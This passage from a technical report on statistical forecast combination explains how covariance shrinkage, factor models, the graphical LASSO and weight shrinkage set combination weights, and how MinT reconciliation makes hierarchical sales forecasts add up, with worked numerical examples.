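| Liu and Vasnev, US unemployment | 6 | About 24 quarters, rising to 79 | Worst MSE 2.4 times the best | Equal weights | Equal weights, by 3% |
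| Clemen and Winkler, US GNP | 4 | 20 quarters | Small | Equal and inverse-variance weights | Both simple rules, by about 17% |
| Elliott, US GDP | 3 | At least 15 shared quarters, two thirds of them for estimation | Small | Equal weights | Equal weights in 64% of the triplets |
| Stock and Watson, output growth in seven countries | Up to 73 per country | At most 164 quarters | Unstable over time | Equal weights, and weights based on past errors | Equal weights among the best; no separate result for covariances |
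| Genre and colleagues, ECB survey | Many | Fewer than 60 quarters | — | Equal weights, and weights based on past performance | Equal weights over most rules for growth and unemployment; less clear for inflation |

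## Can covariances be used without estimating each one freely?

With 20 forecasts, full-covariance weights depend on 210 estimated variances and covariances, while inverse-variance weights depend on 20. A forecaster can estimate fewer quantities than the full matrix requires, and still use some information about how the errors move together, by making assumptions about the covariance matrix or the weights themselves. The forecaster gives up some of the accuracy that the true covariances would offer but gets weights that change less from one sample to the next.

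### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Shrinkage averages the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler target. A common target is the same matrix with every covariance set to zero. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) gives the formula for this version:

**shrunk matrix = λ × (variances only) + (1 − λ) × (estimated matrix)**

Shrinkage with an intensity λ between 0 and 1 multiplies each estimated covariance by 1 − λ and leaves the variances unchanged. Setting λ = 0 gives full-covariance weights, and setting λ = 1 gives inverse-variance weights.

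In the sales example, where the error variances are 2 and 4 and the covariance is 1, halving the covariance moves the weight on forecast 1 from 0.75 to 0.70. Other targets pull it further:

| Target | Matrix halfway to the target | Weight on forecast 1 halfway | Weight at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own variances, no covariance | 2, 0.5 / 0.5, 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Equal variances, no covariance | 2.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
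| Equal variances, same covariance | 2.5, 1 / 1, 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

When errors are highly correlated, a small amount of shrinkage has a large effect. The next table uses the earlier pair, with variances of 1 and 1.21 and a true correlation of 0.95. The last column gives the range of extra MSE across the three estimates.

| Reduction in the covariance | Weight if the estimate is 0.92 | Weight if it is 0.95 | Weight if it is 0.98 | Extra MSE |
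|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.38 | 2.44 | 0% to 14% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 3% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 8% |

Reducing the covariance by a tenth removes most of the instability, but reducing it by half also removes nearly all the useful information, so the combination is hardly better than one with inverse-variance weights.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004) showed how to estimate a suitable λ from the past errors themselves. For a single covariance, the expected squared distance between the shrunk estimate and the truth is (1 − λ)² times the estimate's sampling variance plus λ² times the squared covariance. It is smallest at

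λ = sampling variance / (sampling variance + squared covariance)

With many pairs, the numerator and denominator become sums over all of them. For the pair in the table and 20 past errors, the rule gives a λ of about 0.1. If the true covariance is zero, λ is 1. The rule minimises the error in the matrix entries, but a different λ may give the most accurate combined forecast.

Ledoit and Wolf later proposed nonlinear shrinkage, which adjusts each eigenvalue of the matrix by its own amount. In *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), a study of day-ahead electricity prices, nonlinear shrinkage never beat linear shrinkage, even for a matrix with 240 rows. The choice of which correlations to keep mattered much more than the type of shrinkage.

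Clemen and Winkler's Bayesian method of 1986 uses a prior matrix Σ₀ for exchangeable forecasters as its target. As Wang and colleagues give the formula, the forecaster averages the inverses of the two matrices:

Σ*⁻¹ = (ν₀ Σ₀⁻¹ + T Σ̂⁻¹) / (ν₀ + T)

Here Σ̂ is the matrix estimated from T past errors, and ν₀ is the number of past errors the prior counts for. Because the weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse, they are an average of equal weights and full-covariance weights. They equal the full-covariance weights when ν₀ is zero and approach equal weights as ν₀ grows. In the sales example, forecast 1 gets a weight of 0.63 if the prior has variances of 3 and a covariance of 1 and counts for six past errors, the same number as in the table.

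### One correlation for every pair

Another way to save on estimation is to let the forecasters differ in accuracy but assume that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Twenty forecasts then require 20 variances and one correlation. With sᵢ for forecaster i's error standard deviation, inverting the matrix makes each weight proportional to

(1/sᵢ) × [1/sᵢ − c × (sum of all the 1/sⱼ)], where c = r / (1 + (m − 1)r)

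If the common correlation r is zero, the optimal weights are the inverse-variance weights. If r is 0.5 and four forecasters have error standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the optimal weights are 37.5% on each of the three better forecasters and −12.5% on the worst, for an MSE of 0.625. Inverse-variance weights give 0.734 and equal weights 1.000. Shrinking the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 would still give 0.654, so most of the gain over inverse-variance weights remains despite a substantial error in r.

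In *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, Soule and colleagues (2024) derive an optimal value for the common correlation and give Bayesian estimators of it, which pull a noisy estimate towards a prior value. The method beat the alternatives in their own tests on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short records.

The assumption of a common correlation fails when some forecasts are near-copies of each other. If all forecasters are equally accurate, it always produces equal weights. In the earlier example of two estimates with a correlation of 0.9 and a third independent of both, the method would miss the 8.7% reduction in variance from using the full covariance matrix.

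### A common factor

A one-factor model resembles Elliott's split of each error into a shared shock and an individual part, but it lets forecasters respond to the shock f by different amounts and treats the individual parts uᵢ as independent:

eᵢ = bᵢ f + uᵢ

The loading bᵢ measures how strongly forecaster i's error responds to the shock f. If f has a variance of 1, the covariance between two forecasters' errors is the product of their loadings, so 20 forecasts require 20 loadings and 20 individual variances. According to Chan, Stock and Watson, Figlewski used such a model of forecast errors in 1983.

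If dᵢ is the variance of uᵢ, the weights are proportional to (1 − k bᵢ)/dᵢ, where k is the same for all forecasters. A forecaster who responds unusually strongly to the shock gets less weight, possibly a negative one. If all the loadings bᵢ are equal, the shock doesn't affect the weights, which are then inversely proportional to the individual variances dᵢ rather than the total error variances.

This can matter even when no forecaster overreacts. In Elliott's example with individual variances of 1, 5 and 5 and a shared shock with a standard deviation of 3, ordinary inverse-variance weights raised the MSE by 3.7%. Weights based on the true individual variances would raise it by less than 0.1%, but using them requires separating the individual errors from the shock, which also takes estimation.

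A forecaster can also shrink the covariances towards the factor model, and so towards the pattern a common shock would produce, instead of towards zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this target in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* and cite Chen and Zhao (2025) for its value in combining forecasts.

Chan, Stock and Watson apply a factor model to the forecasts themselves, treating each one as a noisy reading of the best possible forecast. They use principal components, the weighted sums that capture most of the forecasts' joint variation. Regressing the outcome on one or two components avoids estimating a weight for every forecast. Wang and colleagues report that Rapach and Strauss (2008) and Poncela and colleagues (2011) also found this more accurate than least squares on all the forecasts.

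Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) sorted forecasts into clusters by past performance, averaged the forecasts within each cluster and estimated weights only for the cluster averages. With four clusters, this requires 10 variances and covariances, however many forecasts there are. Using one cluster gives the simple average, while giving each forecast its own cluster means estimating every variance and covariance again. Clustering by performance does not necessarily group forecasters who make the same mistakes.

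### A sparse inverse matrix

In the regressions behind the inverse matrix, which predict each forecaster's errors from everybody else's, most of the coefficients may be close to zero when there are many forecasters. The graphical LASSO assumes that many are exactly zero. It chooses the inverse matrix Θ that minimises

trace(Σ̂Θ) − log det Θ + λ × (sum of sᵢ sⱼ |θᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the past errors if they are normally distributed. The last term penalises the off-diagonal entries θᵢⱼ and sets small ones to zero. Without a penalty, the solution is the ordinary inverse, which gives the full-covariance weights. A large enough penalty sets every off-diagonal entry to zero, so the weights ignore covariances. The algorithm cycles through the forecasters, running a penalised regression for each one, until the matrix stops changing.

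Lee and Seregina (2021), in *Learning from Forecast Errors*, point out that a common shock conflicts with this assumption. It links every pair of errors, so few entries of the true inverse are zero. When they simulated 50 forecasts with two common factors, the graphical LASSO wrongly set almost all the links to zero, even with 1,000 observations. Their factor version works in four steps:

1. Estimate the common factors and each forecaster's loadings by principal components.
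2. Subtract the common part from the errors.
3. Apply the graphical LASSO to what is left.
4. Put the common part back with a standard formula for the inverse of a sum of matrices, and compute the weights from the result.

They prove that the weights approach the optimal ones as the record grows, provided that few links remain once the factors are removed.

Lee and Seregina tested the method on monthly US data from 1960 to July 2020. For each of seven series, they built 120 forecasting models that differed in the number of factors and past values used, and estimated them on a rolling window of 120 months. The table gives MSEs relative to the simple average of the 120 forecasts.

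| Series | Factor version, 1 month ahead | Factor version, 4 months ahead | Plain graphical LASSO, 1 month ahead | Plain graphical LASSO, 4 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| S&P 500 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Consumer prices | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Real consumption | 1.37 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| M1 money stock | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.73 |
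| Unemployment rate | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.34 | 0.16 | 2.98 | 3.96 |

Over all four horizons, the factor version beat the simple average in 24 of 28 cases. It lost for consumption one month ahead and for the money stock at two, three and four months.

Some of these ratios are too good to reflect covariances alone. For unemployment one month ahead, the target is the ratio of next month's rate to this month's, which is normally close to one. The simple average had an MSE of 0.25, so its root MSE was 0.5, about half the quantity being forecast. Some of the 120 models had about 20 coefficients estimated from a short window, and few forecasters would give such models equal weight without checking them. Dropping the worst models or using inverse-variance weights might have produced much of the improvement, but Lee and Seregina tried neither.

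### Allowing for structural breaks

The links between forecasters can also change, for example in a recession. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, estimate a separate inverse covariance matrix for each period between breaks. They add a second penalty, β, on the differences between neighbouring periods' matrices. If β is zero, each period's matrix is estimated independently, and if it is very large, all the periods share one matrix. When estimating the factor loadings, they give errors from before the break a fraction of the weight of those after it.

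They applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey, using forecasts two quarters ahead from 1999 to 2022 or early 2023. They kept 59 forecasters for growth, 56 for inflation and 45 for unemployment, and estimated the weights over windows of 20 to 50 quarters. When a window has fewer quarters than there are forecasters, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so full-covariance weights cannot be computed without some restriction.

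The competing methods included linear and nonlinear shrinkage, each with and without a common factor. For all three variables, the methods with a factor did better than those without, but when Lee and Seregina used a factor and left the remaining covariances unrestricted, the results were among the worst. The version with breaks was always in the group of statistically best methods for growth and inflation, which moved sharply after the financial crisis and during the pandemic. For unemployment, which had no strong breaks, the version without them did better.

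These results look more favourable than those of Genre and colleagues, who found few rules that beat the simple average on the same survey. Part of the difference may come from how Lee and Seregina handled missing answers. They kept forecasters who had missed at most 45% of the rounds and filled the gaps with a machine-learning algorithm. Filling a gap by interpolation can use later forecasts, which nobody had at the time.

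### Shrinking the weights

A forecaster can also leave the matrix alone, compute full-covariance weights ŵ from it and move them part of the way to equality:

w = λ × (1/m) + (1 − λ) × ŵ

Let A be the percentage by which equal weights raise the MSE above its optimal level, and B the percentage by which estimation error in ŵ raises it. If the estimated weights are right on average, the loss from the mixture is

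**loss = λ²A + (1 − λ)²B**

The mixture's error is smallest at λ = B/(A + B), where it equals AB/(A + B). This is lower than both A and B, the errors of the two rules being mixed. Blanc and Setzer, in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, describe the choice in statistical learning terms, noting that equal weights have no estimation variance but are biased because they do not respond to the data.

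The table applies the formula to cases from earlier in the report, with B from the exact formula (m − 1)/(T − m).

| Case | Loss with equal weights (A) | Loss with estimated weights (B) | Best λ | Loss at the best λ | Loss at λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances 1 and 1.21, correlation 0.8, 20 past errors | 2.5% | 5.6% | 69% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Variances 1 and 4, correlation 0.8, 20 past errors | 156% | 5.6% | 3% | 5.4% | 40% |
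| Elliott and Liao's four forecasters, no negative optimal weights, 40 past errors | 1.5% | 8.3% | 85% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Elliott and Liao's seven forecasters, negative optimal weights allowed, 50 past errors | 12% | 14% | 54% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

Shrinkage helps most when the two losses are about the same size, as in the last row, where it halves them. For the four forecasters, who resemble a typical group in a survey, even the ideal λ gives an MSE only about 0.2% lower than the simple average does, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data.

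Diebold and Pauly (1990) derived a more flexible version from a Bayesian regression. Wang and colleagues describe its weights as a matrix-weighted average of the least-squares weights and the prior weights, which may be equal. The weights can therefore move away from their least-squares estimates by different amounts, and those estimated precisely from the past errors stay close to their estimates.

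Diebold and Shin (2019) recommend dropping some forecasts before shrinking. A LASSO regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, sets some of them to exactly zero. A second step pulls the weights of the k surviving forecasts towards equality, for example by minimising

average squared error + λ × (sum of |wᵢ − 1/k|)

With no penalty, the "egalitarian" LASSO leaves the selected forecasts with their least-squares weights, and with a large penalty it weights them equally. It suits the situations in which Elliott found that averaging all the forecasts falls furthest short of the best combination, because the best combination there drops some forecasts and averages the rest.

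*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) minimises the error variance of the combined forecast plus a different penalty, based on past performance. Li and colleagues choose the covariance estimator and the penalty on the weights separately, so a forecaster can shrink both the covariance estimates and the weights.

### Why a ban on negative weights acts like shrinkage

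Jagannathan and Ma showed that requiring non-negative weights has the same effect as reducing some entries of the covariance matrix. The requirement affects forecasts whose errors have high estimated covariances with those of the other forecasts. Among many estimates, the highest are often too high by chance, so reducing them tends to correct an error.

The ban also limits how wrong an estimated weight can be. For the pair with a correlation of 0.95, estimated weights of 1.06, 1.38 and 2.44 all become 1. The combined forecast is then the better of the two forecasts, with an MSE 1.7% above the optimum, compared with 9% for equal weights.

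When the weights must sum to one, banning negative weights is a special case of the LASSO, which limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum equals one plus twice the total size of the negative weights, so a limit of one rules out negative weights and a higher limit allows some. For variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, a limit of 1.2 gives weights of 1.1 and −0.1 and an MSE of 0.90, about halfway between the MSE with unrestricted weights and the MSE with no negative weights.

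In practice, the case for negative weights is a case for such intermediate limits. Radchenko and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary cut-off for the weights, since an optimal weight may be negative, and they propose choosing the cut-off to suit the data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which combines the outputs of several AI language models, also supports allowing negative weights. Its learned weights depended more on how much a model's errors differed from the others' than on the model's accuracy, and negative weights allowed individually weak models to improve the combination.

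Few studies isolate the effect of the ban. Zou and colleagues observe that most also require the weights to sum to one.

### Choosing how much to shrink

Each of these methods needs a number that sets how strongly its assumption is applied, and the best value depends on quantities the forecaster does not know. For example, the formula λ = B/(A + B) requires A, the loss from equal weights, which depends on the true covariance matrix. Estimating A from the same short record brings back much of the uncertainty that shrinkage was supposed to reduce.

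Many researchers hold back part of the data and choose the value that gives the best forecasts for it. Lee and Seregina (2023) estimate the weights on the first two thirds of each window, then use the last third to choose each of the two penalties from six values. For a 20-quarter window, that means comparing 36 combinations on about seven quarters.

Seven quarters are too few to distinguish between the settings reliably. Suppose one setting gives the optimal weights and another gives an MSE that is 5% higher. If the errors are normal and independent over time, the measured difference over seven quarters has a standard error of about 17% of the MSE. The standard error would fall to half the true difference only after about 320 quarters. With 36 settings to compare, one will probably look good by luck.

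Lee and Seregina argue that their method is superior by construction to using only data from after a break, because β can be set to zero. That guarantee holds only for the quarters used to choose β, so a poor choice can still make the next forecast worse.

A formula can set the tuning parameter without holding out data. Ledoit and Wolf's formula for λ is one example. In 2021 Lee and Seregina used another, the extended Bayesian information criterion, which adds log T + 4 log m to the score for every non-zero entry in the inverse matrix. They chose the penalty with the best total score. They preferred this criterion partly because repeatedly holding out data tends to overfit when there are many forecasts. But both formulas assess the estimated matrix, not the combined forecast.

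The forecaster can also fix the amount of shrinkage in advance. At λ = 1/2, the loss is (A + B)/4, which is never more than half the larger of the two losses and is below both when the larger is less than three times the smaller. For the second pair in the table, λ = 1/2 is a bad choice because the loss from equal weights is 28 times the loss from estimation. Shrinking towards inverse-variance weights makes more sense when some forecasters are clearly better than others.

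### Which methods have beaten the simple average?

Non-negative weights have the broadest support, from Gunter (1992), Aksu and Gunter (1992), and Conflitti and colleagues. But the two 1992 studies share an author, and the evidence is that these weights are at least as accurate as the simple average, not that they are more accurate. Principal-component regression has done well in studies by separate research groups, but their shared finding is only that it beats least squares, which is easier to beat than the simple average when there are many forecasts.

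The evidence for the other methods comes mainly from the researchers who proposed them. Lee and Seregina found that their factor version of the graphical LASSO beat the simple average on both US and European data. The researchers who proposed the common-correlation method and the 2026 penalty based on past performance also ran the comparisons that support them. Even in Clemen and Winkler's own tests, their Bayesian method did no better than the simple average.

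## How does the same choice arise when forecasts must add up?

A retailer may want sales forecasts for the whole company, each region and each store. Store sales add up to regional sales, which add up to company sales. Series related in this way form a hierarchy. A year's total and its four quarterly figures also form a hierarchy.

Forecasters usually model each series separately, and different departments may do the work. The unadjusted forecasts, called base forecasts, seldom add up. Suppose a company with two regions has forecasts of 100 for its total sales, 45 for region A and 48 for region B. The regional forecasts add up to 93, which is 7 less than the forecast for the total. Someone who plans from the total would prepare for more business than someone who plans from the regions. Forecasts are coherent if they add up exactly as the series do, and reconciliation adjusts the base forecasts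 to make them coherent.

The older methods use forecasts from only one level. Bottom-up forecasting adds up the lowest-level forecasts, which gives 45, 48 and 93. Top-down forecasting keeps the total and divides it in fixed proportions, such as the regions' historical shares. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) traces the argument between the two back to the 1960s. Supporters of top-down forecasting thought detailed data contained too many errors, while supporters of bottom-up forecasting thought aggregation lost too much information. Top-down forecasts are biased in general, even if the base forecasts are not, because fixed proportions are right for only one division of the total. Both methods discard forecasts that may contain useful information, a practice Bates and Granger objected to in 1969.

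### The MinT formula

Reconciliation methods that use every base forecast start from the summing matrix S, which records how the series add up. It has a row for each series and a column for each bottom-level series, with a 1 wherever the bottom-level series is part of the row's series. For the two regions it is:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The base forecasts (100, 45, 48) form a column ŷ. A linear reconciliation method multiplies ŷ by a matrix P, which produces revised forecasts for A and B, and then by S, which adds them up. The result SPŷ is always coherent. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the reconciled ones are too, as long as PS is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This condition means that reconciliation leaves base forecasts unchanged if they already add up.

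Minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, is a widely used way of choosing P. It comes from Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. Let W be the error covariance matrix of the base forecasts. Since the outcomes are coherent, the errors of the reconciled forecasts are SP times the base forecast errors, and their covariance matrix is SPWP′S′. The trace of this matrix is the sum of its diagonal, so it is the total error variance of all the series. MinT makes it as small as possible without introducing bias. The reconciled forecasts are

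**ỹ = S (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹ S′W⁻¹ ŷ**

From right to left, the factors work as follows:

- W⁻¹ gives more influence to accurate base forecasts and allows for the errors they share, as Σ⁻¹ does in the full-covariance weights.
- S′ collects, for each region, the information from every series that includes it.
- (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹ separates the regions again, since the total contains information about both, and scales the result so that coherent forecasts stay as they are.
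- S adds the revised regional forecasts up.

Suppose the base forecasts for Total, A and B have uncorrelated errors with variances of 4, 1 and 2. Dividing each forecast by its variance and collecting the results gives 100/4 + 45/1 = 70 for A and 100/4 + 48/2 = 49 for B. The revised forecasts then solve two equations:

1.25 A + 0.25 B = 70
0.25 A + 0.75 B = 49

The solution is 46 for A and 50 for B, so the total is 96.

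If all three base forecasts were of the same quantity, S would be a column of ones. The formula would then give the full-covariance weights, so ordinary forecast combination is a special case of MinT.

Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. The gap between the total and the sum of the regions has an error of its own, d, which is Total's error minus A's and B's. MinT changes each forecast by

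−(gap) × (covariance of its error with d) / (variance of d)

If the errors are uncorrelated, the covariances of the Total, A and B errors with the gap d are 4, −1 and −2, and the variance of d is 7. When d is 7, reconciliation therefore lowers the Total forecast by 4 and raises the forecasts for A by 1 and B by 2.

### Choosing the covariance matrix

Nobody knows the true W, so forecasters have to put something in its place. Li and colleagues list the standard choices:

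| Method | Matrix used for W | Variances | Covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (OLS) | The identity matrix | Assumed equal | Ignored |
| Structural scaling | The number of bottom-level series in each series, on the diagonal | Set by the hierarchy | Ignored |
| Variances only, or weighted least squares (WLS) | The variances of past errors, on the diagonal | Estimated | Ignored |
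| MinT(Sample) | The sample covariance matrix of past errors | Estimated | Estimated |
| MinT(Shrink) | The sample matrix shrunk towards its diagonal | Estimated | Estimated, then reduced |

OLS reconciliation corresponds to equal weights, variances-only reconciliation to inverse-variance weights, and MinT(Sample) to full-covariance weights. Structural scaling has no counterpart among the earlier rules. It assumes that the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that a series made up of ten bottom-level series has ten times the error variance of each one.

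Estimating the full matrix is a larger task here than in most combinations of forecasts. Hyndman and colleagues give the example of Australia's official classification of occupations, whose lowest level has 340 groups. These groups alone have 57,970 variances and covariances. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, write that shrinkage is generally recommended when there are many series or few past errors. However, their own software defaults to OLS because it is simple and needs no past errors. OLS ignores the variances as well as the covariances.

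Estimating W for forecasts several periods ahead is also a significant challenge, according to Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*. The usual solution is to assume that W is a multiple of the matrix for one period ahead. The multiple cancels out of the MinT formula, so only the relative sizes of the variances and covariances matter. But these may change with the horizon, for instance if unforeseeable shocks come to dominate the errors.

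### The example with covariances

Suppose that Total's error has a covariance of 1 with each region's error, that the regions' errors are uncorrelated, and that the variances are still 4, 1 and 2. The covariance of A's error with d is then 1 − 1 = 0, so MinT does not change A's forecast. For Total the covariance is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, for B it is 1 − 2 = −1, and the variance of d is 3. MinT therefore lowers Total's forecast by 4.67 and raises B's by 2.33.

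The table compares the methods. The last two columns assume that the matrix with covariances is the true one.

| Method | Total | A | B | Error variance of A | Sum of the three error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 45 | 48 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Bottom-up | 93 | 45 | 48 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| OLS | 97.67 | 47.33 | 50.33 | 1.33 | 6.00 |
| Structural scaling | 96.50 | 46.75 | 49.75 | 1.19 | 5.63 |
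| Variances only | 96 | 46 | 50 | 1.06 | 5.43 |
| Covariances halved | 95.80 | 45.70 | 50.10 | 1.03 | 5.38 |
| Full covariances | 95.33 | 45 | 50.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

Ignoring the covariances raises the total error variance by about 2%, and ignoring the variances too, as OLS does, raises it by 12.5%. OLS divides the gap equally among the three forecasts, even though Total's error variance is four times A's.

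Wickramasuriya proves that MinT with the true W gives every series an MSE no higher than OLS or the base forecasts do. This guarantee does not hold when W is wrong. In the example, OLS and variances-only reconciliation both make A's forecast worse than its base forecast.

OLS is guaranteed never to increase the sum of squared errors, regardless of the covariance matrix. This is because it moves the base forecasts to the nearest coherent set, measured by the sum of squared changes, and the outcome is always coherent. In the example, the sum of squared errors falls by 49/3, or 16.3, whatever the outcome. MinT is better on average but can be worse on a particular occasion. If sales turned out to be 100, with 50 in each region, the sum of squared errors would be 29 for the base forecasts, 12.7 for OLS and 46.9 for MinT with full covariances.

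### From regression to MinT

Hyndman and colleagues treated reconciliation as a regression problem. They wrote the base forecasts as

ŷ = Sβ + ε

Here β contains the expected future values of the bottom-level series, and ε is the amount by which the base forecasts miss the expected values. Later papers call ε the coherence error or reconciliation error. If its covariance matrix Σ were known, generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated errors, would give the best unbiased estimate of β. Hyndman and colleagues noted a similarity to methods for balancing national accounts dating back to Stone and others in 1942.

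Hyndman and colleagues thought it might be impossible to estimate Σ for a hierarchy with thousands of series, so they assumed that the errors at the upper levels were approximately the sums of those at the bottom level. They proved that, under this assumption, generalised least squares gives the same answer as OLS whatever the bottom-level covariances are. This result is a weak reason to ignore covariances, because if the assumption held exactly, the base forecasts would already add up and there would be nothing to reconcile. They acknowledged that the assumption was only an approximation.

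In 2016 Hyndman, Lee and Wang moved to weighted least squares, which needs only the variances of ε. They could not estimate these easily either, so they used the variances of the base forecast errors instead.

*Forecasting hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* (2015), the working paper that introduced MinT, showed that Σ cannot be estimated in practice even with plenty of data. The regression's residuals are the differences between the base and reconciled forecasts. With two regions and OLS, they are always one third of the gap for Total and minus one third for A and B. Even a long record of residuals therefore gives information only about the variance of the gap, while Σ has six unknown entries. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because outcomes also contain unforeseeable shocks, which hide how far the forecasts were from the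 expected values.

MinT replaces Σ with W, the covariance matrix of the ordinary forecast errors, which a forecaster can estimate from past outcomes. Researchers regarded the two approaches as different for several years, until Wickramasuriya proved that they give the same reconciled forecasts. Each base forecast error is an unforeseeable shock minus the coherence error. Because the outcomes and their expected values always add up across the hierarchy, the shocks do too, so they affect neither the gap nor how MinT divides it.

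In the example, the matrix with covariances would arise if each region had an unforeseeable shock with a variance of 1. The two shocks would add 2 to Total's error variance, 1 to each region's, and 1 to the covariance between Total and each region. That would leave coherence errors with variances of 2 for Total, 0 for A and 1 for B, and no covariances. A's forecast would then be as good as any forecast could be, so MinT leaves it unchanged and closes the gap between Total and the sum of the regions by moving Total twice as far as B. We could not use past errors to distinguish this case from one with shock variances of 0.5 and correlated coherence errors, but the reconciled forecasts would be the same in both.

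The shocks act like the shared shock in Elliott's analysis, which adds to the MSE of every combination without affecting the best weights. Variances-only reconciliation is simpler but cannot remove them. It adjusts A's forecast because its error variance is 1, although all of that variance comes from a shock that nobody could have forecast. Covariances between the errors for a total and its parts are normal in hierarchies, since unexpected sales in region A are also unexpected sales for the company.

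Wickramasuriya points out that someone who uses OLS may be assuming that the coherence errors, not the base forecast errors, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This assumption may be realistic if the base forecasts stay close to the expected values.

### Direct and indirect forecasts

Reconciliation can also be interpreted as forecast combination in the sense of Bates and Granger. The company has two forecasts of region A's sales. The direct forecast is 45. The indirect forecast is the total minus the forecast for B, or 100 − 48 = 52.

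The direct forecast has an error variance of 1. The indirect forecast's error is Total's error minus B's. If the base errors are uncorrelated, its variance is 4 + 2 = 6 and it has no covariance with the direct forecast's error. Inverse-variance weights are then 6/7 and 1/7, and the combination is

(6/7) × 45 + (1/7) × 52 = 46

This is the variances-only result. With the covariances, the indirect forecast's error variance falls to 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, and the covariance between the two forecasts' errors is 1. The formula for two forecasts then gives the direct forecast a weight of (4 − 1)/(1 + 4 − 2) = 1, so the combination is 45, the same as MinT with full covariances. The variances (1 and 4) and correlation (0.5) are the same as in an earlier two-forecast example, where the second forecast added nothing to the first.

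The same calculation works for B, which has a direct forecast of 48 and an indirect forecast of 55. With covariances, the direct forecast gets a weight of 2/3 and the indirect forecast 1/3, so the result is 50.33. OLS fits the pattern too. It treats all base forecasts as equally accurate, which implies that the indirect forecast, which contains two of them, has twice the error variance of the direct forecast and gets a weight of 1/3.

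*Understanding forecast reconciliation* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2021) uses direct and indirect forecasts to explain why reconciliation improves accuracy. Its level conditional coherent method divides a large hierarchy into smaller ones, each containing the bottom level and one higher level. In each smaller hierarchy, the method leaves the upper-level forecasts unchanged and adjusts the bottom-level forecasts to add up to them. It then takes a simple average of the results for the different levels, and this average can also include the bottom-up forecasts.

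For the two regions, keeping Total at 100 and sharing the gap in proportion to the regional variances gives 47.33 for A and 52.67 for B. Averaging these with the bottom-up forecasts gives 46.17 for A and 50.33 for B, for a total of 96.50. Hollyman and colleagues thus use inverse-variance weights within each small hierarchy and equal weights across levels. They left out covariances, as is common in forecast combination, according to Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021), which extdesired the method so that it can also revise the upper-level forecasts.

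### One combination for each bottom-level series

Hollyman and colleagues' interpretation applies only to their own method and assumes uncorrelated bottom-level errors. Li and colleagues prove, without either restriction, that **MinT is the same as computing full-covariance weights separately for each bottom-level series**, provided each combination includes enough indirect forecasts.

Consider a company with regions A and B and two stores in each, AA and AB in the first and BA and BB in the second. Store AA has four forecasts:

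- its own base forecast, AA
- its region minus the other store, A − AB
- the company minus the three other stores, Total − AB − BA − BB
- the company minus the other region and the other store, Total − B − AB

In general, each bottom-level series has one direct forecast and as many independent indirect forecasts as there are series above the bottom level. With three such series (Total, A and B), each store has four forecasts. Hollyman and colleagues' method omits the last forecast in the list because region B does not contain store AA, so the forecast for B never contributes to the forecast for AA.

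In their proof, Li and colleagues first show that every linear reconciliation method which preserves unbiasedness is equivalent to some set of weights on these forecasts, with each store's weights summing to one, and vice versa. They then look for the weights that minimise the total error variance of all seven series. Solving for each store's four weights separately gives exactly the same answer as solving for all 16 together, even though the errors in a region's forecast depend on how the errors of its stores' combined forecasts covary.

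The separation works because full-covariance weights give the combination's error the same covariance with the error of every forecast of store AA. These forecasts differ only by gaps in the hierarchy, so the combination's error must be uncorrelated with every gap. If the combined forecasts' errors for AA and AB are both uncorrelated with every gap, so is their sum. The forecast for region A is then also as accurate as it can be, and the levels don't conflict.

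The separate problems still use the covariances between base forecasts of different stores. AA's third forecast, for example, contains the forecasts for AB, BA and BB, so its error variance depends on their covariances. The separate problems don't use the covariances between one store's candidate forecasts and another's. The result holds for any invertible covariance matrix used in place of W, including a diagonal one, but it assumes that the forecaster does not penalise the weights. Li and colleagues therefore offer both a joint and a series-by-series version of their penalised methods.

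### Correlations created by the hierarchy

For the company with only two regions, variances-only reconciliation is exactly inverse-variance weighting of the direct and indirect forecasts. The direct and indirect forecasts for A share no base forecast, so if the base errors are uncorrelated, the errors of these two forecasts are too. The same holds for any number of regions, as long as there is only one level above them.

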